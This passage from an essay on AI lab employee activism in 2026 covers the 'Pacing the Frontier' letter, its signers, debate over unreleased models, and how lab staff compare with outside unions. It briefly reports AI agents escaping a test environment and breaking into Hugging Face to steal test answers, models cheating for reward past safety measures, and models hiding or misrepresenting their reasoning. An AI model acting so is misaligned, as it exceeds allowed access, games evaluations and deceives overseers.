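That same week, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google also said it had already changed the contracts of new hires, but researchers wanted it to change the old ones too. Until it does, former employees have to rely on the executive's promise, which does not cover current employees.

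Employees can more plausibly take credit for this concession than for anything that followed "Right to Warn". Google announced it within days of the Post's report and about two weeks after Liguori resigned, and no new law or court ruling is known to have required it. But the change for new hires apparently came first, so the publicity may only have sped up a decision Google was already moving toward.

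### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

The statement is about a different but related danger. AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which would let AI systems help build their successors. Progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and society might need to buy time. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. The signers therefore asked only that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes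 automated.

The signers did not ask any company to pause, or say what level of danger would justify a pause. They set no deadline and did not threaten to refuse work or resign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one, with a third party that could check whether everybody was complying.

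This modesty was deliberate, or at least useful. The blogger thezvi argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether to slow down now, and that stronger wording would have meant fewer signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the signers were "softpedaling". He objected to the phrase "emerging risks", since a reader could take it to mean today's security breaches when a signer meant human extinction. He has a point about the ambiguity, and it also makes the signature count hard to interpret, because the 1,134 signers don't necessarily share a view of the problem.

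### Who signed

That was the total on the first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the signature list, shows 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by August 2.

Of the heads of the four biggest employers on the list, only Dario Amodei of Anthropic appears among the senior signers. Several of his co-founders also signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Nanda signed again, as did Daniel Ziegler, another "Right to Warn" signer, who now works at Anthropic. So did Liguori, three months before she resigned.

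The table compares first-day signatures with each company's headcount. The headcounts for Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind are approximate. Andrew Trask collected them from LinkedIn, and thezvi quotes his calculation.

| Employer | Signatures on the first day | Approximate headcount | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (DeepMind only) | 1.9% |
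| Google | 191 | over 190,000 (all of Alphabet) | 0.1% |
| Meta | 62 | over 70,000 | under 0.1% |

Trask divided the number of signers from all of Google by DeepMind's staff alone. Some of those signers work elsewhere in the company, so 1.9 percent somewhat overstates DeepMind's share. Meta's share looks tiny partly because most of its employees don't work on frontier models.

About 1,000 people had signed the April letter against classified military work at Google, five times as many as the Google employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. At OpenAI, by contrast, some 330 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, while only about 100 had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", the letter on military uses. The campaigns ran for different lengths of time and reached different people, so these numbers don't measure opinion very well. But they suggest that a lab's staff can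 organize around how AI is used without organizing to the same extent around how fast it develops.

### Did employees move their companies, or speak for them?

There is plenty of evidence that the companies were speaking through their staff. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development on June 4, nearly two months before the letter. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers also asked nothing of their employers. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes an objection from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote, "They could just stop." Other critics suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would keep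 smaller competitors out, though nobody has proved that motive.

Sinofsky's objection works better against Amodei than against an ordinary researcher, who cannot stop a company by signing something or by leaving. It also does not address the statement's main claim, that a lab which stops alone just lets another take the lead. The economist Christian Catalini raised the same problem about countries, asking why China would wait if American labs slowed down. The signers had no answer yet and wanted the government to help find one.

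Many employees also went further than their companies. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll said the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the tools without waiting for the US government. Almost a quarter of first-day signers withheld their names, including some at Anthropic and OpenAI. This suggests they weren't simply doing what their bosses wanted, although they may have been hiding from the public rather than from management.

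Meta's signers had the most to lose. Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day Meta's chief scientist signed. KQ2 reported that Meta declined to comment on the statement and Google did not immediately respond.

At Anthropic, the statement mostly repeated company policy. At OpenAI, it looks like a joint effort by staff and management. It resembles insider action only at Meta and perhaps Google, and neither company is known to have changed course because of it.

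OpenAI did slow down that summer, but for another reason. By the day after the letter was published, Altman had said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. The pause was evidently partial or short, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described the model as a major advance in science, coding and cybersecurity. It also quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the statement, warning that no lab could keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

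Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) backed the letter on August 4 in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and called for mandatory rules, which the signers had not requested. In September, the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws responded in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). The employees had asked the government to act first, but these legislators wanted the labs to agree on a framework for pacing development themselves, and to do it immediately.

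### The November debate over unreleased models

By late November, debate inside the labs had shifted to unreleased models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely.

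The sources described two technical problems. First, labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but the most advanced models increasingly leave out their real reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

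Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable. One option was to use the strongest models only inside the company, perhaps while selling outsiders access to particular products for business, science or mathematics. Others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people who knew about the models feared management would put profits ahead of safety.

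OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. These measures would restrain release and pace if the companies stick to them, but neither company credited its employees. Mills's sources described a debate, not a campaign with a petition or a list of demands.

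Anthropic's spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A lab could still use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one. Withholding it would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but would not slow the automated AI research that worried the signers in July. The employees who want to stop training altogether are asking for a limit on the pace of development, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there are.

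## Do employees have more power over AI labs than outside unions?

Employees who want their company to stop training new models have an advantage over everyone else who wants that, because they do the training. Academics and union organizers have both argued that this gives AI workers unusual power over their employers. Members of outside unions, such as those for reporters, actors and university IT staff, mostly work outside AI companies and deal with AI as users, subjects or competitors.

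### Why insiders might have more power

Belfield, who attributed the early protests to shared culture and scarce talent, took his definition of bargaining power from labor economics: the ability to inflict losses on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing your own. By that measure, AI researchers looked strong in 2020. Tech products need constant upkeep, so management could not just wait out a dispute. Replacements were hard to find, and specialists with little experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Researchers also went to the same few conferences and shared professional norms, which made it easier to act together. Their main weaknesses were that few belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

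Lab employees also know things that outside unions don't. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021) identified three grounds on which workers demand a say over AI: the system harms them, they built it, or they understand it better than others do. An outside union usually relies on the harm to its members. A lab's researchers can argue from what they built and what they know, and they may spot a danger before regulators know the model exists. Secrecy within a company can limit this advantage, as it did at Google with Project Maven.

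DeepMind's organizers made much the same argument in 2026. They told Steinhorn that the company worries about losing staff, has had no layoffs in years, and would struggle to train replacements because the technology changes so quickly. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October, said the teams behind Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT maintain systems that "cannot afford strikes". Organizers have a reason to say this during a recruitment drive, but an essay in IPS Journal also describes engineers who build generative AI as expensive to hire and hard to replace.

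Belfield went further in an appendix, suggesting that employees might be "veto players", people who must agree before anything can change. In his model, AI companies would work widely with the military only if the government, management and staff all consented. Google's 2026 Pentagon deal was a fairly direct test of this model and contradicted it, because management signed without the consent of the staff who objected.

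One of Belfield's conditions had also changed. He thought Google was more exposed to public opinion than Palantir because Google relied on consumers and Palantir relied on large clients, but by 2026 the Pentagon was a large client of Google's too.

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's staff have shown most clearly how much power employees can gain by threatening to quit. On November 17, 2023, the company's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. By the end of November 20, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97 percent) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was back on November 22.

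The threat was credible because the signers would have lost little by leaving. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported that Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI staff. The signers also had powerful allies in OpenAI's investors, who were trying to bring Altman back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. So the episode doesn't show what employees could have done alone.

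The staff revolt also did nothing to slow OpenAI. Employees wanted their chief executive back, and they overruled the board, the only body with the formal power to restrain him. Some of the people behind his removal had worried about how he handled safety and commercialization. A revolt in favor of slower development would lack most of the advantages that helped this one succeed. Investors would probably oppose it, and employees who left for a competitor would help that company develop its own models.

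### When another supplier takes the work

The most serious problem for employees is that when they refuse work, another company or another group of employees can do it instead. How much a refusal achieves therefore depends on what those others do.

Suppose three companies can fill a military contract. Company A would do it for as little as $100 million, B for $110 million and C for $130 million, and the buyer would pay up to $200 million. A company wins by bidding just below its cheapest remaining competitor. A could start at once, while B would need two more months and C six.

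| Companies whose staff block the contract | Winner | Price | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | Just under $110 million | None |
| A | B | Just under $130 million | 2 months |
| A and B | C | Up to $200 million | 6 months |
| A, B and C | None | None | Until one of them gives in |

If all three companies are equally cheap and equally ready, a refusal by A's staff only changes which company the buyer pays. If B and C are worse or slower, the refusal hurts the buyer, and it hurts much more if employees at B refuse too.

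In February 2026, the market for military AI looked close to the case with equal suppliers, because OpenAI stepped in within hours of Anthropic's refusal. The news site Hvylya, summarizing The Atlantic, reported that Altman was already negotiating OpenAI's own deal when he said earlier that week that the company would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons.

Employees tried to solve this problem with "We Will Not Be Divided", a joint letter meant to get staff at competing companies to refuse together. As the table shows, refusing together is the right approach in principle. But a joint letter only shows each group where the others stand, and it does not stop their managers from signing an agreement.

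Substitution also limits how much employees can slow AI development. If the leading lab is four months ahead of the next one, a halt at the leader delays the frontier by four months at most, unless the second lab also slows down. The delay could be shorter if the leader's researchers join the second lab. Employees who want to slow development therefore need support at several labs, probably in more than one country.

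### Pay, departures and founders' control

Lab employees often own part of the company they would be restraining. Steinhorn traces the weakness of tech unions partly to high pay and stock options, a practice that goes back to Hewlett-Packard in the late 1930s. Shares give employees a personal reason to want growth, but how much they stand to lose depends on the demand. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $2,000 if turning down a contract lowered the company's value by 0.1 percent, and $400,000 if a long pause in training lowered it by 20 percent. Equity is therefore a much bigger obstacle to slowing development than to refusing one customer.

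Belfield pointed out that high pay also helps dissenters, because their savings let them afford to quit and they can usually find another well-paid job. He cited a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers.

But every such departure takes a critic out of the company. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal, Fortune (2026) reported. Liguori stopped work the day after Google announced its own deal, using sick leave and holiday for what Biddle calls a personal sick-out, and later resigned, so the DeepMind union drive lost a committed member. Some of the people who remain may also have been more loyal from the start. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff are unusually devoted to their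 founder and mission, though some are reportedly interested in organizing over corporate governance. This is a secondhand view from a competitor's employee, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

Employees who leave can still help the campaign by speaking publicly. Employees told Steinhorn that management became more cautious with the union organizers after Liguori's public criticism. This caution probably helps the campaign more than one extra member would, but speaking out works best for people willing to risk a lawsuit.

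Founders' voting power is a further obstacle. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet through shares with extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, so employees cannot expect other shareholders to force a change. However, voting control cannot stop employees from quitting. OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman but had to take him back when nearly all employees threatened to leave. Employees at Alphabet or Meta would need similar numbers, and they would be opposing the founders, whereas OpenAI's employees were supporting one.

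### Strikes when AI does the research

A strike works by withholding labor the employer needs, but AI is doing a growing share of the labs' own research and programming. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn they want to unionize now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

How much automation weakens a strike depends on whether AI agents can work without people. If agents do 80 percent of a lab's research work and don't need people to continue, a total strike cuts the lab's output by a fifth. If every project needs someone to choose the question and check the results, the same strike eventually stops all the research, and each remaining researcher has more power than before the automation.

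That power may not last, though. Management would find it easier to offer large bonuses to 50 essential people than to 5,000, or to choose 50 who were unlikely to strike. It might also respond to a strike by letting the agents work with less supervision, which would be a bad result if the employees were striking over safety.

A research strike of the kind DeepMind staff have discussed would also take time to hurt the company. The company would keep earning money from its existing models, and would fall behind its competitors only later, as the strikers held back improvements to the next ones. A strike by the people who keep current systems running would do damage sooner, and Liguori's argument about maintenance applies best to them.

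AI companies may need their researchers least when AI automates AI research. Employees would then have less leverage to slow AI development during the period that most worried the signers of "Pacing the Frontier".

### What outside unions have won

Outside unions can't withhold the labor that trains a model, but they have far more members, money and votes than lab employees do. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* reports that unions represented about 16.5 million American workers in 2025, or 11.2 percent of the total. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together employ a tiny fraction of that number. A national union can pay organizers and lobbyists between disputes and support members through a strike. It can also sign contracts that an arbitrator will enforce, whereas Google was free to delete its weapons pledge.

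These contracts increasingly cover AI. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. Politico's management introduced AI reporting tools without the union's agreement, and the tools made errors. The union took the dispute to arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a rule requiring studios to get an actor's consent before replacing them with an AI replica. Under the contract at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, AI should support workers rather than replace them, and management must notify the union and negotiate before it deploys new AI tools.

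The University of California's IT staff have a similar right to bargain over how their employer deploys AI. In May 2026 their union applied to add 2,100 people to its bargaining unit, for a total of 8,400. Belasco, an officer of the union's Los Angeles chapter, believes that no tech union in the country is bigger (*We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America*, 2026).

All these terms govern what an employer does with AI in its own workplace, and none limits how a lab trains its next model. Even Microsoft, which develops AI, accepted limits only on how it uses AI at ZeniMax. This is partly because, as the IPS Journal essay explains, American law only requires an employer to bargain with its own employees. The NewsGuild can negotiate with Politico because it represents Politico's reporters, but OpenAI has no duty to negotiate with the union.

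Such clauses may also fail to cover freelancers and subcontractors, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), which lists limited technical expertise among the weaknesses of collective bargaining over AI. Lab employees could supply that expertise.

Unions have more freedom when they lobby, but they have mostly asked for the same kind of protection. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has a Tech Institute that backs bills such as the No Robot Bosses Act and the Stop Spying Bosses Act. In spring 2026 it helped lead a letter to Congress, published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The signers, including the Communications Workers of America, the Service Employees International Union and the Writers Guild of America West, wanted federal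 law to protect workers from discrimination and other harms of AI on the job, and to set "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. They did not ask for any limit on training more capable models, although the Future of Life Institute, best known for warning about extreme risks from AI, signed later.

The part of the letter about states could still affect the labs. California's SB 53 applies directly to companies that train frontier models, and a federal law overriding state rules could void it. By defending state authority, unions help protect safety laws that they did not write and that have little to do with their members' jobs.

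Few tech workers belong to a union that could negotiate any of this. Steinhorn cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 3.7 percent union membership in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with about 10 percent in other jobs. Axios reports that unions represent 4.4 percent of workers in computer occupations.

### What studies of tech worker organizing found

Most research on this subject counts protests or interviews organizers, and neither method can easily show whether the protests worked. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched news archives for collective action in the tech industry from 2010 to 2020. Of more than 300 cases, 25 involved AI, and ten of those targeted specific corporate contracts. Others were about the pay and treatment of people who label data, moderate content or drive for apps. They searched in English and found only what the press had covered, so they probably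 missed quiet protests and many outside rich countries.

Tech worker protest seems to have peaked in the late 2010s. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, narrowed 11,859 American newspaper articles published up to March 2025 to 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft. Leaks to the press and passive internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22 percent of the actions. Working conditions were the most common cause, at 28 percent, while war and the treatment of Palestinians together accounted for 14 percent. Abdalla argues that successes have become rarer because companies retaliate more and write contracts that they cannot cancel under staff pressure. That fits Google's record, but his counts don't measure how often workers won. He also acknowledges that the apparent decline in protest could mean that newspapers covered it less.

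Protests over ethics may help unions form later. In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) ran regressions on a dataset they built of activism at tech companies. They found that labor activism was more likely six months to a year after social activism at the same company. They think employees who protest together come to trust one another and to see management as an opponent. DeepMind's union drive, which began when Google dropped its weapons pledge, looks like an example. The data can't rule out that something else, such as bad management, causes both kinds of activism.

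Organizers describe a weaker position than claims about scarce talent suggest. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 American organizers at 28 workplaces, who said that fragmented and unstable work made organizing harder. The team recruited volunteers through social media, an organizing conference and personal contacts, and three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns. The interviewees also included customer support and logistics workers, so the results may not apply to a well-paid researcher at OpenAI.

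### Use, release and pace

AI company employees and outside unions have both restrained how AI is used, but the employees put pressure on companies that sell AI and the unions on companies that buy it. Google's staff got their employer to give up Project Maven, and Politico's reporters got theirs to give up an AI tool. The reporters' victory is easier to defend because it rests on a contract. The Google protest concerned something far more important, but another company could take over the work.

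Neither group is known to have stopped the release of a frontier model. Google employees came closest in 2018, when they opposed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that the company later canceled. Belfield records that two of them warned that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Employees have an advantage because they can object to a model while it is still secret. An outside union would have to wait until someone told it about the model, or persuade legislators to require testing before release.

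AI company employees have more potential power than outside unions to slow AI development, but they haven't slowed it. Only employees could stop the work directly, and even the research strikes proposed at DeepMind were meant to win limits on military use rather than slow development. Outside unions have not made slower training a priority. Their contracts might reduce demand for AI a little, but a few dozen newsroom agreements won't change how much a lab spends on its next model.

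### Whether the two are really separate

Some of the best-organized employee groups, including the Alphabet Workers Union and the DeepMind organizers, already belong to large national unions, and employee groups and national unions have campaigned together. On February 27, 2026, seven worker organizations published their first joint statement (Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, 2026). The signers included the Communications Workers of America, the Alphabet Workers Union, DeepMind's union branch and a union of Amazon warehouse workers. They told Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's terms for military AI and to disclose contracts with immigration agencies. They also predicted that the Pentagon would quickly bring in other models if Anthropic refused, and asked Congress to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance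 and violence. In March, several of the same groups asked Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' data without a warrant.

Employees and outside unions can complement each other. DeepMind's researchers can threaten to stop work on Gemini, and a national union can pay for lawyers, lobby Parliament or Congress, and keep a campaign going after its leaders resign. But a union has power inside a lab only if enough of the lab's staff join and are willing to act. No organization of OpenAI or Anthropic employees signed either statement, and Google agreed to its classified Pentagon deal two months after the first one.
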